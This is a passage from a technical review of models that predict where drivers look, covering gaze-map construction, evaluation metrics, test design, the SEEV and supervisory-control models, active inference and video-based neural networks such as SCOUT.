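The paper's figure of 1,823,159 fixations must count something other than separate fixations. The shortest fixation in the data lasted 110 milliseconds, and only about 115,000 fixations of that length fit into 3.5 hours.

Repeated viewings help because a map from 20 people is less sensitive to one person's habits than a map from four. But they don't add new crashes, and a model trained on EyeCar still has only 21 to learn from. Since every video ends in the same kind of crash, participants may also have learned after the first few to watch the vehicle in front, a warning that drivers on a motorway don't get.

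### Turning fixations into a gaze map

To make a gaze map, researchers usually start with an empty grid the size of the video frame and put a 1 at each pixel where a fixation fell. They then blur the grid, because people see sharply over a small area and not at a single pixel. Liu and colleagues write this as

*S*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *F*(*i*, *j*) · *G*(*x* − *i*, *y* − *j*)

where *F* is the grid of ones and zeros and *G* is a Gaussian, a smooth round hill. If the blur is the same in every direction, *G*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2*σ*²) / (2π*σ*²), and a larger *σ* makes the hill wider. Each fixation becomes a hill, and the map is the sum of all the hills. Suppose that three people look at nearby points on a van and a fourth looks at a pedestrian well away from it. After dividing by the total, the hills on the van hold a probability of 0.75 and the hill on the pedestrian holds 0.25.

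DR(eye)VE needs another method because one driver gives very few points per frame. Palazzi and colleagues combined the gaze points from 25 frames, or one second, around each frame. They shifted the points to allow for the car's movement, then took the highest hill at each pixel instead of adding the hills. This keeps brief looks visible, but the map no longer shows how long the driver looked at each place. Suppose a driver looks at one point on the road in 23 of the 25 frames and at a traffic light in the other two. Adding the hills would give the light 8 per cent of the map's total. Taking the highest gives the road and the light equal hills, so the light gets 50 per cent.

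The researchers also had to transfer each gaze point from the view of the driver's glasses to the view of the roof camera. In *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023) found that the two cameras were more than a second out of step in 10 per cent of the videos. The original maps also included blinks and saccades, during which people see very little, and marked glances at the speedometer as points on the road. When a driver looked out of a side window, the gaze point could land almost anywhere in the picture.

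The researchers realigned the videos, removed blinks and saccades, and moved gaze points that fell outside the frame to its nearest edge. Training and testing ViNet, a general model of where people look in videos, on the corrected gaze maps cut its average error by a third, without any change to the model itself.

### Three measures of fit

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model's map is from the map of human gaze. Let *pᵢ* be the human probability for cell or pixel *i* and *qᵢ* the model's probability, with each map adding up to 1. Then

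*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

The divergence is 0 when the maps are identical and has no upper limit. It becomes large when people looked somewhere that the model gave a low probability. Giving some probability to a place where nobody looked raises it much less.

The formula fails if the model gives a probability of 0 to a place where someone looked, so programmers add a tiny constant to *qᵢ*, whose size can greatly change the result. For the same pair of maps, Kotseruba and Tsotsos got divergences of 3.53, 5.14 and 9.89 with three commonly used constants. The original DR(eye)VE program gave −2.71 with one of them, although a true divergence cannot be negative. Divergences from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same program and constant.

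The correlation coefficient measures whether the two maps are high and low in the same places:

*CC* = Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*qᵢ* − *q̄*) / √[Σᵢ (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² · Σᵢ (*qᵢ* − *q̄*)²]

Here *p̄* and *q̄* are the average values of the two maps. A coefficient of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship. Swapping the two maps leaves the coefficient unchanged, so it treats a missed look and a false prediction alike.

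Shuffled AUC (area under the curve) uses individual fixations. Let *f* be a fixation from the frame under test and *n* a fixation from some other frame. The measure is the probability that the model's map gives *f* a higher value than *n*, with ties counting as half:

*sAUC* = Pr[*q*(*f*) > *q*(*n*)] + ½ Pr[*q*(*f*) = *q*(*n*)]

A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ordinary AUC compares *f* with points chosen at random from the whole picture, so a model can do well by always predicting the centre, where people usually look. In the shuffled version, most of the comparison points lie in the centre too, which removes that advantage. Baee and colleagues chose it for this reason.

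The score also depends on how researchers draw the map of human gaze. ViNet's average divergence was 1.21 on the corrected DR(eye)VE, 1.04 on BDD-A and only 0.31 on Look Both Ways. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute the low figure to heavy blurring in Look Both Ways, because a model can match a widely spread gaze map without being precise.

### Why a fixed map can score well

Gaze recorded during driving tends to settle on the road straight ahead, as do the predictions of models trained on it, a pattern called centre bias. Palazzi and colleagues found that drivers mostly looked towards the vanishing point, where the edges of the road seem to meet, and did so more consistently as the car went faster. This is sensible, since much of what matters first appears there, but it also means a model can do well by predicting the same gaze map for every frame, whatever the video shows. Xia's team found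 that, without a precaution against overfitting, their model easily got stuck predicting a small patch in the centre of every frame.

A grid of four cells shows how an average can hide this. Suppose cell 1 is the road ahead, cell 2 is a side road, and a model always predicts (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). In 95 of 100 frames, the driver's map is identical to the prediction. In the other five, the driver checks the side road, and the map is (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1).

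The divergence is 0 in the 95 ordinary frames. In each of the other five, cells 3 and 4 contribute nothing because the maps agree there, which leaves

0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.7) + 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.1) = 0.6 ln 7 ≈ 1.17

The average over all 100 frames is 0.05 × 1.17, or about 0.06. This score looks excellent, even though the model missed every look at the side road.

Shuffled AUC compares the map's value at a frame's own fixation with its values at fixations from other frames, counting each tie as half. Suppose that each frame has one fixation, in the driver's most likely cell. In an ordinary frame, the value at the frame's own fixation ties with 94 of the other 99 and is higher than five, which gives (47 + 5) / 99, or 0.53. In a frame with a look aside, it is lower than 95 and ties with four, which gives 2 / 99, or 0.02.

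| Measure | 95 ordinary frames | 5 looks aside | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (lower is better) | 0 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Correlation coefficient (higher is better) | 1 | −0.33 | 0.93 |
| Shuffled AUC (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The fixed map scores exactly at chance (0.5) on shuffled AUC, while it would score 0.85 on ordinary AUC. Even so, average shuffled AUC does not separate good models from bad ones very well here. A perfect model would score 0.98 on the five frames where the driver looks aside but only 0.53 on the ordinary frames, for an average of 0.55. The difference between the two models is obvious only when those five frames are scored separately.

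### Designing a test

A fair test should therefore use a fixed map as a baseline. On DR(eye)VE, Palazzi and colleagues found that a simple Gaussian map reached a correlation of 0.40 with the drivers' maps, and a fixed mean map reached 0.51. A new model that reaches 0.55 would add very little. The team also used information gain, which compares the model's probabilities with those of the average training map, so a model that only reproduces that map scores 0.

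The test should also score rare moments separately. Palazzi's team picked out the parts of each video where the driver's gaze map had a correlation below 0.3 with the video's average map. These made up about 20 per cent of the frames, and annotators sorted them into recording errors, inattention, looks that depended on the individual driver, and looks connected with an action such as turning. The sorting is necessary because unusual gaze may be a recording error. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that giving unusual frames more weight in training could amplify noise.

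It is safer to choose the moments by what the car and the traffic were doing. Using such labels, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that ViNet's divergence was 0.96 when drivers kept their speed and lane, and 2.08 when they turned or changed lanes while speeding up or slowing down. At junctions without traffic lights, it was 1.30 when the driver had priority and 2.58 when the driver had to give way. ViNet's overall average of 1.21 would not show these differences. The model may not account for all of the error, though, because drivers giving way often look at things outside the camera's view, which no model can find in the picture.

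Test frames should come from drivers and roads that are absent from the training data. If researchers choose them at random from the whole dataset, a model could score well by memorising neighbouring training frames. In DR(eye)VE, neighbouring frames are 0.04 seconds apart, and their gaze maps share 24 of the 25 frames of gaze data that go into each. Splitting by event can leave a similar problem. Baee and colleagues randomly divided 400 stopping events from DR(eye)VE into training, validation and test sets. Because the events came from only 74 drives, some test events probably shared a driver and a road with training events.

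For one test on EyeCar, the same team trained on 20 videos and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each video. Each test used a new road scene but not new viewers, because the same 20 people watched every video. To test on new scenes and new viewers together, researchers could set aside four people and four videos. They would train the model on the 272 viewings in which the other 16 people watched the other 17 videos, and test it on the 16 viewings in which the four people watched the four videos. The remaining 132 viewings would have to go unused, which is a large loss for such a small dataset.

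Sharma and colleagues split their data by driver, using 26 for training, five for validation and three for testing. Three is very few for judging how well a model predicts where new drivers look, and all of them drove in the same city.

Tests on a different dataset are harder still. Baee's team trained the model from Xia's team on BDD-A and tested it on lane-keeping scenes. Its divergence was 1.52 on BDD-A and 3.55 on EyeCar. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the teams recorded gaze and drew their maps. But a carmaker would face similar differences when fitting a model to a new car and camera, so the higher figure is probably more realistic.

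### Applying the data to a supervising driver

A supervising driver is not steering, like the laboratory viewers in these datasets, but she could be hurt if she misses something, like the drivers recorded on the road. The driving-instructor task in BDD-A probably comes closest to her role, because an instructor watches someone else drive and decides when to step in. However, Xia's participants had nothing else to do and watched for ten seconds at a time, in clips that all contained braking, whereas a Level 2 driver may supervise for an hour without needing to step in.

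Because the maps leave out the inside of the car, they also cannot show how likely she is to be looking at the road at all. The chance that she is looking at a van ahead depends on this as well as on the map:

Pr(van) = Pr(road) × Pr(van, given that she is looking at the road)

If a gaze map gives the van a probability of 0.3 and the driver spends half her time looking at the road, as the Chalmers drivers did when their eyes were going back and forth, the chance that she is looking at the van falls to 0.15. This assumes that she divides her looks at the road as an attentive driver would. People who watched a television programme in Pardo's simulator did not, since they checked the sides less often.

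Cleaning gaze data can remove looks that matter in partly automated driving. Kotseruba and Tsotsos removed looks at the speedometer and passengers from the corrected DR(eye)VE maps. This makes sense for a model given only the road view, but with Autopilot on, looks down and at the centre stack are among the most important to record.

Some gaze patterns from manual driving probably carry over to automated driving. In Mole's experiment, people looked only slightly further ahead on a curve when the car steered itself, so manual recordings may be a fair guide to gaze on curves. Mirror checks are less certain to carry over, because manual drivers often make them when deciding whether to change lanes, and some automated cars make that decision themselves.

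Researchers could settle the question by recording the same drivers on the same roads with automation on and off. For any new gaze dataset, Kotseruba and Tsotsos recommend videos several minutes long with a 180-degree view, signals from the pedals, steering wheel and indicators, and labels for distraction and looks inside the car. Recordings of supervised driving would also need the state of the automation and the time of every takeover, so that researchers could score a model separately on the seconds before the driver took over.

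## Predicting gaze from what the driver expects and values

Statistical glance models reproduce recorded habits. Other models predict gaze by representing why drivers look at the road. A driver looking down at a screen knows less about the road with each moment and eventually has to look up to find out what has changed. If a model captures how quickly the need to look up grows, researchers can apply it to a display or a lane centring system that no driver has used yet.

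### Looking back when uncertainty has grown too large

*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes how John Senders studied this need in the 1960s by having participants drive in a helmet with a visor that blocked their view at intervals. When the experimenters set the length of the blocked periods, drivers went faster if the periods were short. When the experimenters set the speed and drivers opened the visor themselves, they opened it sooner at higher speeds.

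Senders explained both results in the same way. Drivers become more uncertain while they cannot see, and they keep this uncertainty within a limit by slowing down or looking sooner. They are uncertain about the traffic ahead, which may have changed, and about their own car's position, because wind and bumps push it off line. Engström and colleagues cite two later experiments that fit this account. In one, drivers kept the visor closed for less time when they were closer to the car ahead. In the other, they looked away from the road for shorter periods in curves.

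In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan asked how often someone supervising a machine should check it. Each check takes time from other tasks, but the information it provides becomes less useful as it ages, so the best interval balances these two losses.

On this account, how long a driver looks away from the road depends on how fast the driver's uncertainty grows and how much of it the driver will accept. Automation can affect both. A lane centring system makes uncertainty about the car's position grow more slowly, and a driver who trusts the system may accept more uncertainty before looking up.

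### Shares of gaze in the SEEV model

SEEV, whose name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, is a formula for how people divide their gaze between areas of interest. Its designers made it for pilots, and other researchers later applied it to driving. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give its descriptive form, which covers where people do look, as

*P*(*A*) = *s*·*S* − *ef*·*EF* + (*ex*·*EX*)(*v*·*V*)

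Salience *S* is how strongly area *A* stands out, and effort *EF* is how hard it is to move the eyes there. Expectancy *EX* is how often something new happens in the area. Value *V* is what the driver gains by seeing it or loses by missing it. The lower-case letters are weights. Because the formula multiplies expectancy by value, it predicts few looks at an important area if nothing ever changes there. The result can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so a modeller has to divide each area's score by the total to get its share of gaze.

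A second, prescriptive form covers where people should look, given their tasks:

*P*(*Aⱼ*) = Σₜ (*b*·*Bₜ*)(*r*·*Rₜⱼ*)*Vₜ*

*Bₜ* is how often new information arrives for task *t*, *Rₜⱼ* is the relevance of area *j* to that task, and *Vₜ* is the task's priority. This form omits salience because a bright advertisement should not attract a driver's eyes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos include an effort term in the printed equation, although they describe this form as free of effort. The example below omits the effort term.

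Suppose that a driver has three tasks, with these invented values and with both weights set to 1:

| Task | New information | Priority | Relevance of road | Relevance of mirror | Relevance of display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Watching traffic | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Choosing a route | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In manual driving, the road scores 8 for steering (4 × 1 × 2) and 8 for traffic (2 × 1 × 4), for a total of 16. The mirror scores 2 (2 × 0.25 × 4), as does the display (2 × 1 × 1). When the car steers itself, the driver has less need to look at the road for steering, so the second row of the next table halves the priority of steering. The third row also halves the priority of watching traffic.

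| Situation | Road | Mirror | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Steering matters half as much | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Traffic also matters half as much | 73% | 9% | 18% |

The display's share rises in the second row because the road draws less of the driver's attention, even though the display is no more interesting. In the third row, the display's share rises further and the mirror's falls. A Level 2 system leaves the driver responsible for watching traffic, so the second row shows how she should divide her gaze with automation on. The third shows how she may divide it if she trusts the car to watch traffic as well.

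If the effort of turning towards the mirror took one point off its score, the mirror's share in the second row would fall from 12.5 to about 7 per cent.

### Setting the weights and testing SEEV

The designers of SEEV set its values in advance, based on assumptions about how important each task was and how often its information changed. These assumptions are easier to justify in a cockpit than on a road. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, researchers who applied the model to junctions found the values hard to determine.

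SEEV has nevertheless matched average gaze well. In one experiment, people drove while reading numbers from a screen, and the researchers varied the priority and difficulty of the tasks. The squared correlation between predicted and observed shares of gaze was above 0.9. Another team used simulated junctions, varying expectancy through the amount of crossing traffic and value through the right of way. The model's average error was 6 per cent.

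SEEV did worse when drivers had to read identical signs on both sides of the road. The signs stood out equally, and the right-hand ones took less head and eye movement, so SEEV predicted that drivers would prefer the right, but they preferred the left.

The closest evidence for supervised automation comes from Eisma and colleagues, who concluded that their video viewers' gaze followed expected value. They add that how closely a supervisor should watch the speedometer or the traffic depends on what the automation can do. A carmaker would therefore have to set SEEV's priorities separately for each system, and perhaps again after a software update.

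SEEV's main weakness for takeover is that it predicts only average shares of gaze. An extension called Adaptive Information Expectancy adds changes over time.

Another model that Kotseruba and Tsotsos review, by Johnson and colleagues, chooses each look separately. Following the car ahead, keeping to a speed and staying in lane compete for the eyes, and each task becomes less certain of its own measurement until a look updates it. If *σᵢ* is the uncertainty of task *i* and *ρᵢ* is the uncertainty it can tolerate, the chance that the next look goes to that task is

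Pr(*i*) = exp(*σᵢ* − *ρᵢ*) / Σₖ exp(*σₖ* − *ρₖ*)

The review calls *ρ* a priority, but a larger *ρ* makes a look less likely, so an important task needs a small *ρ*. If the three differences are 1, 0 and −0.5, the most urgent task has a 63 per cent chance of getting the next look, and the others have chances of 23 and 14 per cent.

In the accompanying experiment, participants followed a car and prioritized keeping either a constant speed or a constant distance. When the researchers added noise to the accelerator signal to make speed harder to hold, participants looked at the speedometer more often and for longer, but only if speed was their priority. The model reproduced this result using measurements from the simulator instead of processing the visual scene.

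### A supervisor that moves the eyes

In *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) built a fuller model of a driver using a touchscreen. They assume that people pursue their goals as well as their mental limits allow, an idea close to the bounded rationality that *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) applies to takeover. Pursuing goals well can still lead to unsafe driving, because a driver who badly wants to finish something on the screen may accept a real risk of leaving the lane.

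The model has three agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A driving agent steers and controls speed, a search agent looks for items on the screen, and a supervisor determines which of them uses the eyes. The supervisor receives one number from each of the other agents and a signal showing which one is using the eyes, but no direct information about the road or the screen.

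That number is the agent's value, its prediction of the reward still to come:

*V* = E[*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁ is the reward at the next step, *r*₂ the one after, and *γ* is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the driving agent loses points for leaving the lane, its value falls as soon as leaving the lane becomes more likely, so the supervisor can react to the risk before anything has gone wrong.

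A glance at the screen begins when the supervisor gives the search agent control of the eyes. The eyes take 0.2 seconds to move, and the car keeps travelling during that time with nobody watching. The search agent then looks at one item for a duration set by an established model of eye movements. Meanwhile, the driving agent steers from memory, and its value drops while the search agent's rises. After each item, the supervisor either lets the search continue or sends the eyes back to the road, which takes another 0.2 seconds.

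### How the driver's belief drifts and recovers

When the driving agent has visual input, it receives the car's position, with a small random error, and five estimated distances to the lane edges. Without visual input, it calculates each new position from the previous one. Its estimate of elapsed time is slightly unreliable, and its calculation leaves out random disturbances to the steering, so the estimated position gradually drifts from the true one.

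When the eyes return, the agent combines its prediction with what it now sees. The standard rule weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If *σₚ* is the uncertainty of the prediction and *σₒ* that of the observation, then

new belief = *wₚ* × prediction + *wₒ* × observation

*wₚ* = *σₒ*² / (*σₚ*² + *σₒ*²), *wₒ* = *σₚ*² / (*σₚ*² + *σₒ*²)

Suppose the driver thinks the car is 0.50 m left of the lane centre, with an uncertainty of 0.2 m, then looks up and sees it 0.10 m left, with an uncertainty of 0.1 m. Her earlier belief has a weight of 0.2 and the new observation a weight of 0.8, so she now believes the car is 0.18 m left, close to what she has just seen.

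Jokinen and colleagues define the same two weights but swap them in the update formula, where *wₚ* multiplies the observation and *wₒ* multiplies the prediction. In the example, this would give 0.42 m, so a driver who had just looked at the road would mostly keep her old guess. This is probably a slip in the written formula, because the paper's equation for the uncertainty remaining after a look makes sense only with the standard order. Less importantly, the weights use the noise from only one step. A standard filter would use all the uncertainty built up since the last look, and so would give the new view more weight after a long glance away. The team has released its code, which would show what the program does.

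During a glance away, the agent also keeps track of how unsure it is. Each step of 0.1 seconds adds the same amount to the variance of its position:

*σ*²(next step) = *σ*²(now) + *σₚ*² + *σₜ*²

In this equation *σₚ* is the noise added in one step and *σₜ* is the error in the agent's sense of time.

In a simplified example, the car's error follows a random walk, shifting 0.05 m left or right with equal probability every 0.1 seconds, and the driver looks back when her uncertainty reaches 0.2 m. Her uncertainty after *n* steps is 0.05√*n* m, which reaches 0.2 m when *n* = (0.2 / 0.05)² = 16, so the glance lasts 1.6 seconds. If lane centring halves the error per step to 0.025 m, *n* = (0.2 / 0.025)² = 64, and the glance lasts four times as long, or 6.4 seconds.

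Halving the error makes the glance four times as long because random errors partly cancel out. Errors in a real car cancel less, since a car that points slightly to the left keeps moving left until someone corrects it. If the random errors build up in the car's heading instead, uncertainty about position grows with *n* to the power of 1.5, and halving the error lengthens a 1.6-second glance to only about 2.5 seconds.

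Traffic also limits the effect. If the driver would look up after 1.9 seconds anyway to check the van ahead, lane centring could lengthen her glance from 1.6 to 1.9 seconds at most, however well it steered.

### Rewards, training and lane centring

The supervisor learns from rewards when to look back at the road, rather than following a fixed limit such as 0.2 m. The driving agent scores 0 for staying on the road at about the right speed and loses 1 point for every step off the road. It also loses points for driving more than 10 km/h above or below the speed limit. The search agent loses 1 point for every second it spends taking in items and gains points for finishing, with more for a larger screen. The supervisor's reward is the sum of the two agents' rewards, with driving counted five times, so it loses 25 points if the car is off the road for half a second.

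The team chose the factor of five to give a realistic balance between safe driving and a quick search. The factor represents what drivers want, much like the priorities in SEEV, and changing it would make the simulated drivers look away for longer or shorter periods.

The driving agent trains first. The program blocks its vision at random moments for 0.2 to 5 seconds, so it learns that high uncertainty tends to lead to lost points. The search agent learns to avoid items it has already checked and to prefer short eye movements. Once both agents' behaviour has stabilised, the supervisor learns to divide control of the eyes between them.

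The model includes lane centring as part of the car. A simple program steers sharply away from the edge of the lane when the car gets near it, and otherwise makes small corrections to keep the distances to both edges equal. The rewards stay the same, but an unwatched car leaves the lane less often with lane centring on, so the driving agent's value falls more slowly during a glance and the supervisor lets the search continue longer. At low speed, the driving agent even predicts slightly better results from leaving the steering to the system than from intervening with imperfect vision.

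Jokinen and colleagues describe this learned tolerance as a model of trust. The agent's trust is well founded because the agent has practised extensively with the system. A person who has owned a car for a week, or who overestimates what it can do, may trust it much more or less than its performance justifies.

The learned policy does not prevent every mistake. In a 14-second example run, the car leaves the road at about 12 seconds, while the supervisor is dividing gaze between the two tasks as it learned to.

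To keep the simulated car stable, the program multiplies steering noise by 1 − *v*/150, where *v* is the speed in km/h. This leaves 60 per cent of the noise at 60 km/h, 20 per cent at 120 km/h and none at 150 km/h. Wind still disturbs real cars at 150 km/h, so with this simplification the model's predictions near that speed deserve less confidence.

### Tests in a simulator and in Mercedes-Benz cars

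Jokinen and colleagues first compared the model with people in a driving simulator. Participants drove along a gently curving road at 60 or 120 km/h and searched a screen of six or nine items for a target, which was sometimes missing. This gave eight combinations of speed, screen and task. The team adjusted the model's noise settings until it drove like a person, then compared its average for each combination with the human average:

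| Measure | *R*² | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of glances at the screen | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Sideways position in the lane | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Glances per task | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Time to finish the task | 0.93 | 0.30 |

*R*² describes how closely the predicted averages rise and fall with the real ones, and the root mean square error is the typical size of the prediction error. The model did worst on lane position, where it sometimes predicted less drift than people showed. This is a drawback because the model uses the risk of drifting to explain why drivers look up. The team suggests that differences between the simulated roads may explain the mismatch.

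The second test used cars from Mercedes-Benz's own test fleet, which employees also drove to work and in their free time. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes how such data are collected, using an earlier batch of 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use. A stereo camera behind the steering wheel recorded which area the driver was looking at, and a sequence ended when the driver had not touched the screen for 10 seconds. The researchers left out trips with a passenger, who might have touched the screen. They also left out any sequence in which the automation changed state, so the batch contains no takeovers.

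In that batch, the average glance at the screen was 12 per cent longer with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 20 per cent longer when lane centring was also on. The odds of a glance longer than two seconds rose much more, to 2.7 times the manual-driving level with adaptive cruise control and 3.6 times with both systems on. With both on, the odds that drivers used the map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, while their use of ordinary buttons hardly changed.

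Jokinen and colleagues applied the model to 27,676 sequences from 7,511 trips, recorded between February 2022 and February 2023, without refitting its settings from the simulator study. The model correctly predicted that drivers would look at the screen for less time at higher speeds and for longer with lane centring on. *R*² was 0.97 and the root mean square error was 1.7.

This is good evidence that the model predicts the direction of the effects correctly, and stronger evidence than the simulator result because the team had not tuned the model to these cars. But the comparison has only six points (three speed ranges, each with lane centring on and off), and a model can reach a high *R*² on six averages while getting every one of them wrong. If real glances averaged 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 seconds in the three speed ranges without lane centring, and 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 seconds with it, a model that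 predicted exactly double each time would have a squared correlation of 1 but a typical error of about a second.

The paper gives no unit for the typical error of 1.7, and the figure may be in a unit other than seconds or a misprint. An error of 1.7 seconds would be longer than most glances, since the median off-road glance in the Chalmers data was about 0.85 seconds. *R*² also couldn't then be the share of variation that the model explains, because the six averages would need a standard deviation of almost 10 seconds. It would have to be a squared correlation, which ignores errors of scale. The paper describes the predicted glances as slightly too long with lane centring and slightly too short without it, which fits a much smaller error.

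A model could also match the averages but miss the rise in glances longer than two seconds, which was much steeper in Ebel's batch than the rise in the average. Neither test nor the Chalmers comparison shows how often automation leads drivers to look away.

The simulated road has no other traffic. The model includes only one of the two kinds of uncertainty that Senders described, uncertainty about the car's own position. Its driver would look at the screen as long behind a braking van as on an empty road. Lane centring removes most of the simulated driver's reason to look up, but a real Level 2 driver needs to look up mainly because of what other vehicles may do. Jokinen and colleagues list hazard perception and keeping a distance from the car ahead among the abilities their model lacks.

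### Active inference: looking in order to find out

Engström and colleagues explain the same behaviour with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In their model, a driver compares possible plans over the next four seconds and prefers the one with the lowest expected free energy:

*G*(*π*) = −E[ln *P*(*o*)] − E[*D*(*Q*(*s*|*o*, *π*) ‖ *Q*(*s*|*π*))]

Here *π* is a plan, *o* is what the driver would observe by following it, and *s* is the state of the car and the road. *P*(*o*) is high for observations the driver wants, such as being in the middle of the lane, so the first expectation, called pragmatic value, measures how well a plan serves her goals. The second, called epistemic value, measures how much she expects to learn, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her belief *Q* before and after an observation. Both terms have a minus sign, so a plan scores better if it brings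 the driver what she wants or gives her new information.

Suppose a driver looking at her screen thinks there is an even chance that the van ahead has started to brake. A clear look would settle the question, so its epistemic value is ln 2, or 0.69. If she thinks the chance is 10 per cent, the value falls to 0.33. If the odds are even but heavy spray means that a look gives the right answer only four times in five, the value is 0.19. If she is certain that the van is not braking, a look has no epistemic value, even if she is wrong.

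To simulate a driver texting on an empty, straight road, the team gave the model a strong incentive to look away and added small random disturbances to the steering. The model's uncertainty about its lane position grew during each glance at the phone until looking at the road was worth more than continuing to text. Compared with a driver who never looked away, the model drove more slowly, wandered more within the lane and made more large steering corrections, as people do. When the team narrowed the lane from 3 to 2.5 metres, the model slowed further and looked away for shorter periods.

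Another simulation shows the effect of false certainty. The simulated driver approaches a parked vehicle that may be hiding a pedestrian. If it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that someone is there, it slows down and moves left to see round the vehicle about a second sooner. If it believes there is no chance, it drives straight past at full speed. On this account, a supervisor who became certain that her car would always brake in time would stop checking for the same reason.

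This model has weaker evidence as a predictor of gaze than the supervisor model. Engström and colleagues set its parameters by hand and compared the direction of its effects with published findings, but did not fit it to recorded glances. Most of the simulated glances at the road last 0.2 seconds because the program fully updates the driver's belief in a single step.

A later version, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), adds other vehicles. It simulates a car braking ahead, an oncoming car crossing into the lane and a car failing to give way at a junction. The simulated driver judges distance from how large the other vehicle looks and how fast its image is growing, and makes a new plan only after enough evidence has built up that the old one is failing. The team fitted the parameters by hand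 to the first two situations and used the same values for the third. The model closely reproduced when people reacted and whether they braked or swerved. This supports active inference as an account of braking and steering, but it provides little evidence about glances, because Schumann and colleagues expected epistemic value to play only a small part once a collision was close.

### Experiments that could separate the two accounts

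Both models predict shorter glances away from the road when driving gets harder, so more experiments on curves or narrow lanes would not show which is right. The models differ on why the driver looks up. In the supervisor model, she expects to lose points if she doesn't. In active inference, information also has a value of its own, which gives her a reason to look up beyond any loss she expects.

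An experiment could therefore remove the danger while keeping the uncertainty. Drivers could use a touchscreen at a fixed speed, first in an ordinary lane and then on a very wide, empty runway, where drifting a metre would be harmless. The same gusts of wind would push the car in both settings. The supervisor model, retrained with the runway's wide edges, would keep its gaze on the screen for much longer and hardly react to stronger gusts. Active inference predicts that drivers would still look up to find out where they were, and sooner in stronger gusts. Participants would need plenty of practice on the runway, because they may at first look up from habit, which neither model includes.

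A verbal warning could also be used to test the models. Researchers could tell half of a group that the lane centring sometimes fails on a certain stretch of road, then record everyone's glances there before anyone has experienced a failure. In an active inference model, the warning can change the driver's belief and therefore the next glance. The supervisor model has no input for a warning, so its predictions could change only after it learned from drives in which the system failed.

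Even clear results might not show which kind of model is right, since each can be made to behave like the other. Engström and colleagues note that pragmatic value plays much the same role as reward, and a programmer could give Jokinen's supervisor extra reward for reducing uncertainty, which would make it look up on the runway too.

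## Predicting gaze from road video with neural networks

The models that predict gaze from expectation and value work with very simple traffic or none at all. A neural network can instead use video of the real road from a forward-facing camera. It learns from recordings where drivers look when particular patterns appear in the video, without a theory of why they look there.

### From sixteen frames to one gaze map

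Suppose a car is approaching a junction without traffic lights, where its driver must give way, and a van is coming along the side road. SCOUT, a network built by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, takes the 16 most recent video frames, which cover about half a second. The program shrinks each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the input is about 2.4 million numbers.

The first part of the network, the encoder, turns these numbers into features, which describe what each part of the picture contains. SCOUT's encoder first learned its features from Kinetics-400, a large collection of videos of human actions, and training on driving videos then adjusts them. The encoder has four blocks, each with a coarser grid than the last, so the early blocks describe fine detail and the later ones describe larger parts of the scene.

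The encoder combines information across space and time with an operation called attention, which is unrelated to the driver's attention. For each small patch of video, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the patch's query with the keys of other patches, in the same frame and in neighbouring frames, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If a patch on the van matches three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (*e* raised to each score, divided by the sum of the three results). The patch's new description is the weighted average of the three patches' values. Because the van's position changes from frame to frame, the new description can include its movement.

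The second part, the decoder, starts from the coarsest grid. At each stage it enlarges the grid, adds the encoder's finer features and merges the time steps, until each pixel of the last frame has one value between 0 and 1.

During training, the program compares this map with the recorded gaze for the same frame. SCOUT's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. If the driver's map gives the side road a probability of 0.7 and the network gives it 0.1, the side road adds 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.1), or 1.36, to the loss. Raising the prediction to 0.2 would cut this to 0.88. The program calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next clips. SCOUT goes through the training videos up to 20 times.

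### The first networks for driver gaze

The network that Palazzi's team built for DR(eye)VE has three branches. One takes the colour video, one takes optical flow (how each part of the picture moves between frames), and one takes a map that labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on. The BDD-A network from Xia's team extracts features from each frame separately, then combines them with a convolutional LSTM, a network whose memory is updated at every frame.

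Xia's team also tackled the shortage of unusual looks by oversampling, which meant training their program more often on frames in which gaze had left its usual place. If five frames in 100 show a look to the side, and the program draws each ten times as often as an ordinary frame, they make up about a third of the training examples.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos tried oversampling on a version of SCOUT that used only video. Its average divergence on the corrected DR(eye)VE data fell from 1.08 to 1.01, and from 3.11 to 2.62 when drivers gave way at junctions without lights. But it rose from 1.26 to 1.51 at roundabouts where the driver had priority. Oversampling makes looks to the side more common in training, but gives the network no new information about when drivers make them.

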